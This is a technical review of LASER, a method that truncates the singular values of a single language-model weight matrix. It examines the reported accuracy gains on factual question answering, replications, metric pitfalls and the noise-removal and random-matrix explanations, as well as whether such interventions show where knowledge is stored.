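# Selective rank reduction of language model weight matrices, and whether it shows where functions are stored

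## Singular values, truncation and what it means to locate a function

Rank reduction replaces a matrix with a simpler one, the closest match to the original under a fixed limit on complexity. Engineers use it to compress neural networks. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reported in *The Truth is in There* that applying it to one well-chosen weight matrix of a trained language model, with no further training, can also raise the share of factual questions the model answers correctly. They named the procedure LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. Because LASER changes one identifiable part of the model, its effect might indicate where the model stores knowledge. Whether it does depends on how rank reduction changes the matrix and on what it means for knowledge to be stored in a particular place.

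### The matrices of a transformer block

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The models at issue here are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers, or blocks. At each token position the model maintains a vector of $d$ numbers, with $d$ in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for some large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in; the stream does no processing of its own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update for block $\ell$ as a plain sum:

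$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last block, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

The attention step moves information between positions, and it uses four matrices. The query matrix $W_q$ produces a vector at the current position, and the key matrix $W_k$ produces one at the current position and at each earlier one. Dot products between the query and the keys, after a softmax, give a set of weights that sum to one. The model uses these weights to average the vectors that the value matrix $W_v$ produces, then multiplies the average by the attention-output matrix $W_o$ and adds the result to the stream. (Real models run several such "heads" in parallel.)

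The feed-forward step, also known as the MLP, processes each position separately. Its input matrix $U_{in}$ maps the vector to a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each number, and the output matrix $U_{out}$ maps the list back to $d$ dimensions. Counting those in the attention step, each block has six matrices, and LASER operates on these. Some newer models, such as Llama, also have a gate matrix in the feed-forward step, whose output multiplies that of the input matrix entry by entry (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024, *Small Singular Values Matter*).

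Because every block adds to the stream, the final token scores are also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as one contribution from each attention head, one from each feed-forward layer and one from the original token vector. Changing a single matrix therefore alters both that layer's own contribution to the sum and the input to every later block. The effect on later blocks makes it hard to infer that the matrix itself was responsible for whatever behavior changed.

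### Singular values and truncation

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{\min(m,n)} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the space of inputs and each $u_i$ a direction in the space of outputs. All of them have length one, the $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are non-negative numbers in descending order. What a term does is easiest to see when the matrix multiplies an input $x$:

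$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$$

The $i$-th component measures how much of $x$ lies along $v_i$, multiplies that amount by $\sigma_i$, and produces an output along $u_i$. Components with large singular values are called leading, and those with small singular values are called trailing. Sharma and colleagues call the trailing components "higher-order", meaning later in the list, which is easily mistaken for having larger singular values. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of the matrix.

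Truncation keeps the first $r$ terms of the sum and deletes the rest. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank $r$ or less is closer to $W$ than the truncated sum, whether distance is measured by the spectral norm or the Frobenius norm of the difference. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch a vector of length one, and the truncation error in this norm is $\sigma_{r+1}$, the largest singular value deleted. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the error in this norm is $\sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \dots}$.

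LASER specifies the severity of a truncation by the retained fraction $\rho$, which is at least zero and less than one. A $d \times d$ matrix keeps $\lfloor \rho \cdot d \rfloor$ components, where the brackets mean rounding down. For feed-forward matrices, which are not square, *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives the rule $\lfloor \rho \cdot \min(d_{in}, d_{out}) \rfloor$. With $d = 4096$ and $\rho = 0.01$, a square matrix keeps 40 components and loses 4,056. This is attractive for compression because the 40 remaining components fit into two thin matrices with a total of 327,680 entries, about 2% of the original 16.8 million.

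### A small singular value can decide an answer

Take a matrix with only two components,

$$W = 3\,u_1 v_1^\top + 1\,u_2 v_2^\top,$$

and an input that lies mostly along the second input direction, $x = 0.3\,v_1 + 1.0\,v_2$. The output is

$$Wx = 3(0.3)\,u_1 + 1(1.0)\,u_2 = 0.9\,u_1 + 1.0\,u_2.$$

Suppose the prompt is "Madrid is located in", output along $u_1$ raises the score of "Spain", and output along $u_2$ raises the score of "the" by the same amount per unit. If nothing else affects the scores, the model answers "the". Truncating $W$ to rank one leaves only $3\,u_1 v_1^\top$, so the output becomes $0.9\,u_1$ and the model answers "Spain".

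The deleted component accounts for only one tenth of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm ($3^2 + 1^2 = 10$), but deleting it removed 1.00 out of 1.81 of the output's squared length for this particular $x$, or about 55%. Another rank-one matrix does better on this input. Keeping only $u_2 v_2^\top$ discards nine tenths of the squared norm of $W$, a very poor approximation by the theorem's standard, yet the output error is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for the optimal truncation. For an input with the proportions reversed, $1.0\,v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$, the ordinary truncation removes only about 1% of the output's squared length.

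The theorem guarantees the smallest error in the weights, but it does not account for which inputs the layer receives. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) draws the same distinction. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs that reach the layer on real text, minimising $\|\hat{W} - W\|$ does not directly minimise $\|\hat{W}X - WX\|$. Compression methods now often correct for this with activation-weighted SVD, which rescales the matrix according to its typical inputs before decomposing it. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) argues that even the error in a layer's outputs does not directly capture how truncation affects the model's loss, since later layers may amplify some errors and be unaffected by others.

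The switch from "the" to "Spain" is an improvement only because the leading component happens to favour the correct answer. If the trailing component favoured the correct answer and the leading one a common wrong answer, the same truncation would make the model fail a question it used to get right. The singular values alone cannot distinguish these cases.

The toy example leaves a lot out. A real matrix has thousands of components, a single output direction rarely corresponds to a single word, and a change to $U_{in}$ passes through a nonlinear function before it reaches the stream. Still, when Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt on Pythia-1B, a small openly released model, truncation produced the same flip, changing the top prediction from "the" to "Spain".

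### Accuracy, log-loss and perplexity

Whether a truncation helped depends partly on the measure. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct token receives the highest probability. Top-10 accuracy is the share on which it is among the ten most probable tokens. For longer answers, Sharma and colleagues let the model generate text and check whether it contains the answer. When a question has a small fixed set of possible answers, they count the model as correct if it gives the right one more probability than any other candidate. A model can pass this last test even if it gives the highest probability to a generic word such as "the", because that word is not among the candidates.

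Log-loss is the average of $-\log p$ over questions, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. It is zero when $p = 1$ for every question, and the loss on a question grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is now the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely tokens, and lower is better.

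Accuracy can improve while loss gets worse. If a model gives the right answer probability 0.45 and a wrong answer 0.50 on each of two questions, its accuracy is zero and its average loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.80. If an intervention then moves the right answer to 0.55 on one question and 0.01 on the other, accuracy rises to one half, but average loss rises to 2.60. Sharma and colleagues chose their truncations by accuracy, and they note that in some cases accuracy rose while the loss got slightly worse. A gain in accuracy therefore need not mean that the model's probabilities improved overall, since it can come from a few questions on which the right answer was already close to being ranked first.

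### Three things that "locating a function" can mean

Someone who claims to have located a function in one part of a model may mean that altering the part changes the behaviour (sensitivity), that the part helps produce the behaviour in the unaltered model (participation), or that the part holds the information the behaviour needs (storage). These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to establish sensitivity, the weakest of them, and then write as if one had established storage, the strongest.

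An intervention directly shows sensitivity. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes the usual logic, in which a unit is important if perturbing it changes the relevant behaviour. But many parts can pass this test, because each block works on the accumulated output of all the blocks before it.

Showing that a component participates in a function requires further evidence. Neuroscientists have argued about this for longer than interpretability researchers have. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (2019) considers the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres in the brain. If the only evidence that it transmits information during word learning were that damage to it impairs word learning, we would know that word learning needs the bundle, but we would not have identified a mechanism.

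Research on language models has no settled vocabulary for what an intervention proves. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* holds that causal interventions on a model's units identify necessary units without showing that they are sufficient. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says nearly the opposite about activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with others. It holds that patching identifies internal values that are sufficient to shift the output, without showing that they are necessary. Some of this disagreement is probably only apparent, since damaging a part of a model and replacing its contents are different experiments. Neither paper accepts that a changed output identifies the single mechanism responsible.

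*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adopts a partial remedy from neuropsychology called double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function X but not Y, while damage to part B impairs Y but not X. This is much better evidence than a single impairment, which might only mean that X is more fragile than Y.

The claim that a part stores a function goes further still. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) points out that a part can carry information that nothing downstream uses. A part can also be essential for processing information that came from elsewhere. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), experiments that remove a few units reveal only a limited amount about what any of those units represents, because neural networks often spread information over many units, each of which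 helps to encode several concepts.

The two-component matrix shows how the claims differ. Deleting the second component changes the answer, so the answer is sensitive to it. The first component participates in producing "Spain". But we can't tell from the arithmetic whether $W$ stores the fact that Madrid is in Spain. The input already contained 0.3 units along $v_1$, and an earlier block may have put them there after retrieving the country. In that case, $W$ only multiplied them by three.

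Another reason LASER's gains are awkward evidence about location is that the behaviour improves when something is deleted. The model did not need whatever the trailing components contained to produce the answers it newly gets right. Sharma and colleagues are careful to make "no specific claims regarding locality".

When truncation changes which answers a model gets right, it is unclear what the deleted components were doing and whether the change shows where any function is stored. Sharma and colleagues interpret the trailing components as noise that conflicts with the correct answer until truncation removes it. Chen and colleagues describe the noise more specifically as predictions that depend mainly on the last token, such as "the" after "in". Feed-forward layers tend to learn these predictions, and truncation weakens them. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*,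 interpret truncation as mostly fitting the model to the prompt style and answer format of a particular task. Staats and colleagues find that small singular values can carry information the model needs, especially after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), so deleting them can do real damage.

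## The finding: truncating one matrix can raise accuracy

Engineers who compress networks by rank reduction usually truncate every matrix by the same amount. As the truncation gets more severe, accuracy holds steady at first and then falls. In LASER, published as a preprint in December 2023 and at the ICLR conference in 2024, Sharma and colleagues truncated one matrix at a time and measured the effect of each truncation. Many truncations had no benefit or lowered accuracy. A few, mostly in late feed-forward layers, raised accuracy, in one case by more than 26 percentage points.

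### The search for a matrix

Three settings define a LASER intervention: the type of matrix $\tau$, the layer number $\ell$ and the retained fraction $\rho$. Layers count from 0, so GPT-J, an openly released model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ends with layer 27. The triple $(U_{in}, 27, 0.01)$ means that the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer keeps 1% of its maximum rank, or 40 components out of 4,096, while all other weights stay as they were. (One caption in the paper gives the remaining rank as 4, which would be 0.1%.)

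Sharma and colleagues find a helpful triple by trial, separately for each model and task, because they have no formula for predicting which one will help. They truncate a matrix, measure the model's accuracy on 20% of the task's questions, then restore the original model and try the next triple. They then test the triple with the best accuracy on this validation set on the other 80%. After a first experiment with all six matrix types, they searched only $U_{in}$ and $U_{out}$, where the gains were largest. They list seven values of $\rho$ between 0.9 and 0.01, but several of the winning triples have $\rho = 0.4$, which is not on the list. Sreeram and colleagues, a group that includes Sharma, describe the same kind of search with nine values, including 0.4. With nine values, the search over GPT-J has $2 \times 28 \times 9 = 504$ candidates.

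The best of 504 candidates will score well on the validation set partly by luck, so the separate test set matters. The method still needs data, and the validation set for the largest task contained about 13,000 labelled prompts. Sharma and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that LASER requires "no additional parameters or data", but changed "no" to "minimal" in the ICLR version.

Sharma and colleagues also truncate several matrices in the same model. Each of GPT-J's 56 feed-forward matrices can be left alone or truncated to one of nine levels, which gives $10^{56}$ combinations, too many to test. They therefore use a greedy search, which settles one truncation at a time and builds on the result. They start with the last layer and the smallest $\rho$, and again use validation accuracy to choose.

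### GPT-J on CounterFact

Most of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public. The Pile is about a terabyte of text drawn from 22 smaller datasets. The questions come from CounterFact, a set of roughly 20,000 facts, each phrased in several ways, giving 65,757 prompts. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). CounterFact is named for the false answers it also includes for research on editing models, but Sharma and colleagues tested only the true facts.

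On the held-out prompts, the triple $(U_{in}, 27, 0.01)$ raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. That is about 5,700 more correct answers out of 52,600, far too many to be sampling error. Log-loss also improved, from 5.78 to 5.05, which means that the geometric mean of the probability GPT-J assigned to the correct answer roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.6%. So the gain did not come only from questions where the right answer was already close to first place, although the typical probability remained very low.

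Truncating several matrices raised accuracy to 29.2%. Both the preprint and the ICLR version call this "top-10 accuracy", but they also describe it as 5.2 points better than the best single truncation, which had a top-1 accuracy of 24.0%. The "top-10" label is almost certainly a mistake, because the comparison makes sense only if both figures are top-1 accuracy.

Truncation also made GPT-J less sensitive to wording. Sharma and colleagues found that, among questions GPT-J already answered correctly, the share it got right in every paraphrase rose by about 24.8 percentage points. Truncation therefore affected more than the questions that switched from wrong to right.

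They also describe the gains as systematic, meaning that once the model starts answering a question correctly at one level of truncation, it still does so at heavier levels. This can hold only up to a point, since they report in an appendix that performance improves steadily and then worsens. On CounterFact, the decline appeared when they removed 99.95% of the components.

Even removing a layer completely can give better results than keeping its matrix at full rank, although the low-rank version does better than either. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from reducing what a late feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, and the rest from keeping the leading components. Sharma and colleagues also raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact without the SVD, by setting the smallest individual weights in a late feed-forward matrix to zero.

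Truncation made general language modelling slightly worse. On the Pile's validation split, which GPT-J had not trained on, the model's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when Sharma and colleagues truncated an input matrix, and to 4.9 when they truncated an output matrix. These are increases in log-loss of about 0.04 and 0.02 per token. The researchers suggest that adjusting the temperature, a number that divides all the scores before the softmax, might repair the worsening, but they say they do not yet fully understand what it corresponds to. The average could also hide a large increase in loss on a small share of tokens.

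### Which matrices tolerate truncation

Before narrowing the search, Sharma and colleagues truncated all six types of matrix in every layer of GPT-J, at 15 levels from 10% to 99.75% of components removed, and plotted the resulting loss on CounterFact. Truncating the four attention matrices, even drastically, did little damage but brought only small gains. Truncating the feed-forward matrices raised the loss in early layers and lowered it in later ones, with the change at around layer 20. This pattern was clearest in the input matrix $U_{in}$.

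The truncations that helped deleted a substantial part of the matrix. To check whether the late matrices were already nearly low-rank, Sharma and colleagues computed each matrix's effective rank, an estimate of how many components have appreciable singular values. The late feed-forward matrices of GPT-J have a lower effective rank than the early ones, but the helpful truncations went far below even that level.

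The evidence for this pattern is limited. The comparison between attention and feed-forward matrices comes from one model and one dataset, because all the later searches left out attention matrices. For GPT-J and Llama 2, the best matrices to truncate are mostly in the second half of the network, but for RoBERTa, a smaller and older model, many are near the beginning, and the best layer varies by task.

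### Rare facts gain the most

GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, so Sharma and colleagues could check whether the facts that truncation recovers are common or rare in it. For each CounterFact question, they counted the examples in the Pile that mention both the subject and the answer. They grouped the facts by this count, with fewer than 50 examples in the rarest group and more than 1,000 in the most common. Truncation raised accuracy most on the rarest facts. They conclude that truncation makes weakly learned facts accessible.

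The counts are imperfect because a text can mention Danielle Darrieux and the word "French" without giving her mother tongue, and another can give it while calling her "the actress". These errors probably make the groups less distinct without reversing their order. The measure of the boost is a bigger concern. It divides the number of newly correct answers by the number of originally correct ones. If GPT-J originally got fewer of the rare facts right, as one would expect, the ratio for rare facts would be higher even if truncation recovered the same number of answers in each group. The finding therefore shows that the relative gain is largest for rare facts, but it is weaker evidence that most of the recovered answers are about rare facts.

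### Eight tasks and three models

Sharma and colleagues then applied the search to eight tasks and three models: RoBERTa (355 million parameters), GPT-J, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. RoBERTa fills in masked words rather than continuing a text, so they gave it blanks to fill for questions with open answers. The table shows accuracy on the held-out 80% of each dataset, before and after the best single truncation.

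| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| HotPotQA (questions with long answers) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER (is a claim true?) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer true?) | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
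| Epistemic Reasoning (does one sentence entail another?) | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| Bios Gender (from a short biography) | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Bios Profession (from a short biography) | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |

The average gain is 3.3 points for RoBERTa, 8.2 for GPT-J and 6.2 for Llama 2, but gains vary widely between datasets. On HotPotQA, the triple that did best on the validation questions lowered GPT-J's accuracy on the test questions by 0.1 points. GPT-J's gains of 0.7 points on TruthfulQA and 1.2 on Epistemic Reasoning are about as large as the standard error of a single accuracy measurement on test sets of that size. Its gain of 26.6 points on Bios Gender makes up two fifths of its total gain.

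The Bios Gender result also shows that accuracy can improve while loss gets worse. The prompt contains a biography and a question about whether the person is male or female, and ends with "The person is". Accuracy depended only on which of those two words got the higher probability. Truncation raised accuracy to 97.5%, but the loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.5% for the right word. After truncation, GPT-J nearly always ranked "male" and "female" in the right order, but it usually gave most of the probability to other words.

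In six of the 24 combinations of model and task, accuracy rose while loss got worse. Loss rose only slightly in most of the six, but for RoBERTa on Bios Profession it went from 4.91 to 6.44, so the typical probability the model gave to the right profession fell to less than a quarter of its previous value.

The models are hard to compare on CounterFact because they were scored differently. GPT-J had to produce the answer as its next token, while Llama 2 could generate up to ten tokens, so it could begin with "the" and still get the question right. This may partly explain why GPT-J gained 10.9 points and Llama 2 only 2.0. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J gained 14.1 points on WikidataQA, where it also had ten tokens, and RoBERTa gained only 2.0 on CounterFact, where it had only one token.

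Some of the gains on tasks with two possible answers may have nothing to do with knowledge or reasoning. On Epistemic Reasoning, RoBERTa and GPT-J both start at exactly 37.1%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Sreeram and colleagues later raised GPT-J's accuracy on this task to 62.6% with plain LASER, choosing the triple on 100 random validation questions, and some of their variants reached 62.9%. Since 37.1 and 62.9 add up to 100, the simplest explanation is that the original model gave every question the same label and the altered model gave every question the other one. Similarly, 56.2% appears three times on TruthfulQA, for RoBERTa before and after truncation and for Llama 2 after truncation, as one would expect if 56.2% of the statements had the same label and these models always gave that label. This is an inference from matching numbers, and a count of the models' answers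 would settle it. If it is right, Llama 2's gain of 5.7 points on TruthfulQA, and perhaps much of its gain of 18.6 points on Epistemic Reasoning, reflects a change in how often the model gives each label.

The open-ended factual tasks do not have this problem, because a model cannot score 24% on CounterFact or 66% on WikidataQA by repeating one word. They are the best evidence that truncation can bring out correct answers the original model failed to give.

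Sharma and colleagues also tried LASER outside language, on a small transformer trained on a million optimal games of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. It raised the share of puzzles the model solved from 50.67% to 53%, and its average score from 0.575 to 0.965 out of 10. Sharma and colleagues note that the improvement is much smaller than in language models, and suggest that the effect may be specific to text or may need a larger transformer. A difference of just over two percentage points in one small model is weak evidence for or against the method working outside language.

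### Replications and later models

Sharma and colleagues also report on their project page, *LASER*, that a severe truncation in the later feed-forward layers of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, immediately improved its accuracy on CounterFact by 5 to 6 points. They add that this is "not always the case" and that nothing mathematically guarantees an improvement. They invite outside results for the page's leaderboard, but the entries listed come from their own paper.

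In 2025, Sreeram and colleagues tested RoBERTa and GPT-J on the same eight tasks. They wanted to make the search faster, partly by using gradients to pick out a few promising matrices. The faster search often found the same matrix as the full one, and on CounterFact it gave the same 24.0% accuracy. This is a useful check on the original numbers, but it isn't independent, because Sharma is a co-author.

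Their experiment with 100 random validation questions also shows how much the result can depend on the selection. Most of the gains survived, with accuracy reaching 23.2% on CounterFact and 97.2% on Bios Gender. On FEVER, however, 100 questions were not enough to find a truncation that helps as much as the best one. The chosen triple brought GPT-J only to 50.4%, compared with 56.2% for the full search and 50.2% for the unmodified model.

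Luo, Patel and colleagues (2024), at the University of California, Riverside, provide the most substantial outside evidence. In *TRAWL*, they tested a related method on RoBERTa and GPT-J. They stacked several matrices into a three-dimensional array, or tensor, and approximated the whole stack with a limited number of rank-one pieces, rather than truncating one matrix. Approximating a stack of the two feed-forward matrices from a single layer raised GPT-J's accuracy on WikidataQA from 51.8% to 68.1%, and RoBERTa's from 28.0% to 43.5%. Their figures for LASER match those of Sharma and colleagues, so Luo's group appears to have copied the figures rather than rerun the method.

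The gains again came from the last few feed-forward layers, while attention matrices offered little or nothing. When Luo and colleagues stacked the feed-forward matrices of all of GPT-J's layers together, accuracy dropped sharply. They also divided RoBERTa's layers into thirds and approximated one third at a time, with these results on WikidataQA, where the unmodified model scores 28.0%:

| Matrices | Early third | Middle third | Last third |
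|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.2 | 4.2 | 31.5 |
| Attention | 0.2 | 27.1 | 0.9 |

The first row agrees well with the pattern in GPT-J. The second shows that approximating a third of the attention matrices together can destroy the model's ability to answer, so their tolerance of rank reduction has limits. On Bios Profession, even approximating the last third of the feed-forward layers lowered accuracy slightly, from 64.6% to 63.4%, although Luo and colleagues report a gain on both datasets. Their work supports the claim that late feed-forward layers are the best place for this kind of intervention, but it is not a replication of LASER.

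Elichi and Jbilou (2026), in *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models*, develop another tensor version. They cut each of GPT-J's feed-forward matrices into four square blocks, stack the blocks, and apply a discrete cosine transform (a standard tool from image compression) across the stack. They then truncate each transformed slice by SVD and reverse the transform. At the same retained fraction, they reconstruct the original weights with an error of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.31 to 0.35 for ordinary truncation.

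This better approximation made almost no difference to accuracy. On 500 items from TruthfulQA, with $\rho = 0.70$ in layer 27, ordinary LASER scored 56.0% and the tensor version 56.4%, a difference of two answers. When Elichi and Jbilou altered both feed-forward matrices of the layer, ordinary LASER scored 0.4 points higher. They call the results directional trends, not statistically significant differences. They also give no score for the unmodified model on these 500 items, so the experiment cannot show that either method improved accuracy. The scores of 56.0% and 56.4% are both within one answer of 56.2%, which a model might get on TruthfulQA by always choosing the same label.

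Other researchers have used LASER to study models. Chen and colleagues independently reproduced the effect on a single prompt, where Pythia-1B's output changed from "the" to "Spain". They consider the original gains in deep feed-forward layers consistent with their own findings. Hobbyists also took an interest. In *Open Code*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users ask the makers of one altered model how they chose their truncations and whether they compared the singular values with those of a random matrix. Such exchanges show that people adopted the method, but they are not controlled tests of it.

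All the models with measured gains on question answering date from 2023 or earlier. No like-for-like test of LASER on a model released in 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which truncates the unembedding matrix in models from the Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Removing the trailing 20% of the matrix's components increased the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more than removing the same number at random. In this matrix, at least, the trailing components of newer models matter more than average for next-token prediction. However, LASER leaves the unembedding matrix alone and aims to improve accuracy on a chosen task, so we can't infer from this result whether truncating a late feed-forward matrix would still help a model such as Qwen3 answer questions.

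## The view that truncation removes noise

Sharma and colleagues interpret LASER's gains as the removal of noise. On their account, the leading components of a late feed-forward matrix favour the correct answer to a question, while the trailing components favour other answers. When all the components are present, they conflict, and the model produces a generic word such as "the". Truncation removes the conflict, so the model gives a fact it had learned only weakly. A statistical version of this view is that much of a trained matrix is left over from its random initial weights.

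### Conflicting answers

The hypothesis is based on the mistakes that truncation corrects. On the CounterFact questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation, the unmodified model had mostly answered with very common words such as "a", "the" and "of". Sharma and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of". The leading components favour "Dutch", some of the trailing ones favour "French", and the full matrix produces "the", which the researchers call an "average answer".

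It isn't obvious why a conflict between "Dutch" and "French" should produce "the". Some invented scores show how it could:

| Components kept | Dutch | French | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading only | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Trailing only | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each half of the matrix gives its highest score to a different language, but "the" ranks second in both and has the highest total when the scores are added. So the hypothesis requires both conflicting answers and a generic word that both sets of components score highly. This arithmetic only roughly describes GPT-J, because it ignores the nonlinear function that follows $U_{in}$.

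Sharma and colleagues also describe cases in which the trailing components produce "the" by themselves. These cases need no conflict between answers, because the trailing components favour the generic word, as in the "Madrid" example with two components. "Noise" therefore covers two mechanisms, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

Neither mechanism requires the truncated matrix to store the fact. An earlier block could retrieve "Dutch", and the late matrix could then obscure it. This is consistent with Sharma and colleagues, who state that they make no specific claims about locality. Misra was less cautious when discussing the work on the Microsoft podcast *Abstracts* (Huizinga, Ash and Misra, 2024). He said that if removing a parameter lowers performance on a type of task, the parameter is storing something about that task. He inferred storage directly from sensitivity,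 and the conflicting-answers hypothesis does not depend on that inference.

### Keeping only the trailing components

To find out what the trailing components contribute, Sharma and colleagues reversed the truncation. They deleted the leading components, kept the trailing ones, and ran GPT-J on the questions that ordinary truncation had corrected. The model now gave either a wrong answer of the right semantic type or a generic word. Their examples include these:

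| Prompt | Leading components only | Trailing components only |
|---|---|---|
| The original language of Hussar Ballad is | Russian | Portuguese |
| Emmanuelle Devos's profession is a | Actor | Teacher |
| Mike Holmgren plays in the position of | Quarterback | Goalkeeper |
| Walter Zenga is a professional | Soccer | Photographer |
| The native language of Isaac Massa is | Dutch | The |
| The headquarter of Morr Music is located in | Berlin | the |

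The paper gives twelve examples, six with a wrong entity and six with a generic word, but does not report how often each kind occurs across the dataset. The paper itself says that the trailing components "anecdotally appear" to capture wrong answers of the right type. The match in type can also be loose, since "Photographer" completes the sentence about Zenga but is not a sport.

They then measured the pattern across many questions with cosine similarity. This represents each word as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the vector $a$ for the model's answer and the vector $b$ for the true one:

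$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it is usually higher for words with related meanings than for unrelated words. Sharma and colleagues started with the trailing components and gradually added back larger ones. As they did this, the model's answers changed to common words and the average similarity to the true answer fell. On average, the trailing components gave answers closer in meaning to the truth than the full matrix did.

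This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems. The test covers only questions that the model with the full matrix answers wrongly, usually with a generic word. "Portuguese" is closer to "Russian" than "the" is in almost any set of word vectors, so the measure mainly shows that answers changed from names of things to common words. It can't show that the trailing components contain any information about Hussar Ballad, because the prompt asks for a language and a model with no information about the film could still name one.

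"Portuguese" may also come from the other blocks. Sharma and colleagues changed one late matrix, and all the earlier blocks still added their output to the residual stream. If the components they kept are few and small, the layer adds very little, and the experiment comes close to removing it, which can itself improve results. Comparing the answers with those from a model without the layer would help show where "Portuguese" comes from, but they report only how well that model performs, not which words it produces.

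### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The statistical version of the view offers a way to identify noise without asking the model any questions. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, treat a trained weight matrix as a sum,

$$W = R + S,$$

where $R$ is random and $S$ is structure that the network has learned. Before training, $W$ is all $R$. Each training step replaces some of the randomness with structure from the data, although the data bring in a little randomness of their own. If some of $R$ survives to the end of training, a comparison with a purely random matrix might reveal which singular values belong to it.

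The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes what a purely random matrix looks like. Take a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is the smaller number, and draw every entry independently from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. As the matrix grows with $m/n$ fixed, its singular values fill an interval with the edges

$$\nu_\pm = \tilde\sigma\left(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\right), \qquad \tilde\sigma = \sigma\sqrt{n}.$$

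Within the interval, the density of singular values at $\nu$ is

$$P(\nu) = \frac{n/m}{\pi\tilde\sigma^2\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)},$$

and outside it the density is zero. Only the shape of the matrix and the spread of its entries matter.

A feed-forward matrix in GPT-J has dimensions 4,096 and 16,384, so $\sqrt{m/n} = 1/2$. If its entries were random with $\sigma = 0.02$, then $\tilde\sigma$ would be 2.56 and almost all of the singular values would lie between 1.28 and 3.84. A random matrix of this shape has no singular values near zero, and its largest is only about three times its smallest. At $\rho = 0.01$, LASER would still keep the first 40 components of such a matrix, even though they reflect nothing learned. A singular value outside the interval suggests learning, whatever its position in the list.

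Staats and colleagues use the law as a "zero information hypothesis", treating agreement with it as evidence of randomness and departure from it as evidence of learning. Berlyand and colleagues turn this into a pruning rule. They treat singular values below the upper edge as probably belonging to $R$ and assume that $R$ contributes nothing to accuracy. The rule does not use the lower edge, though Staats and colleagues also find signs of learning among the smallest singular values.

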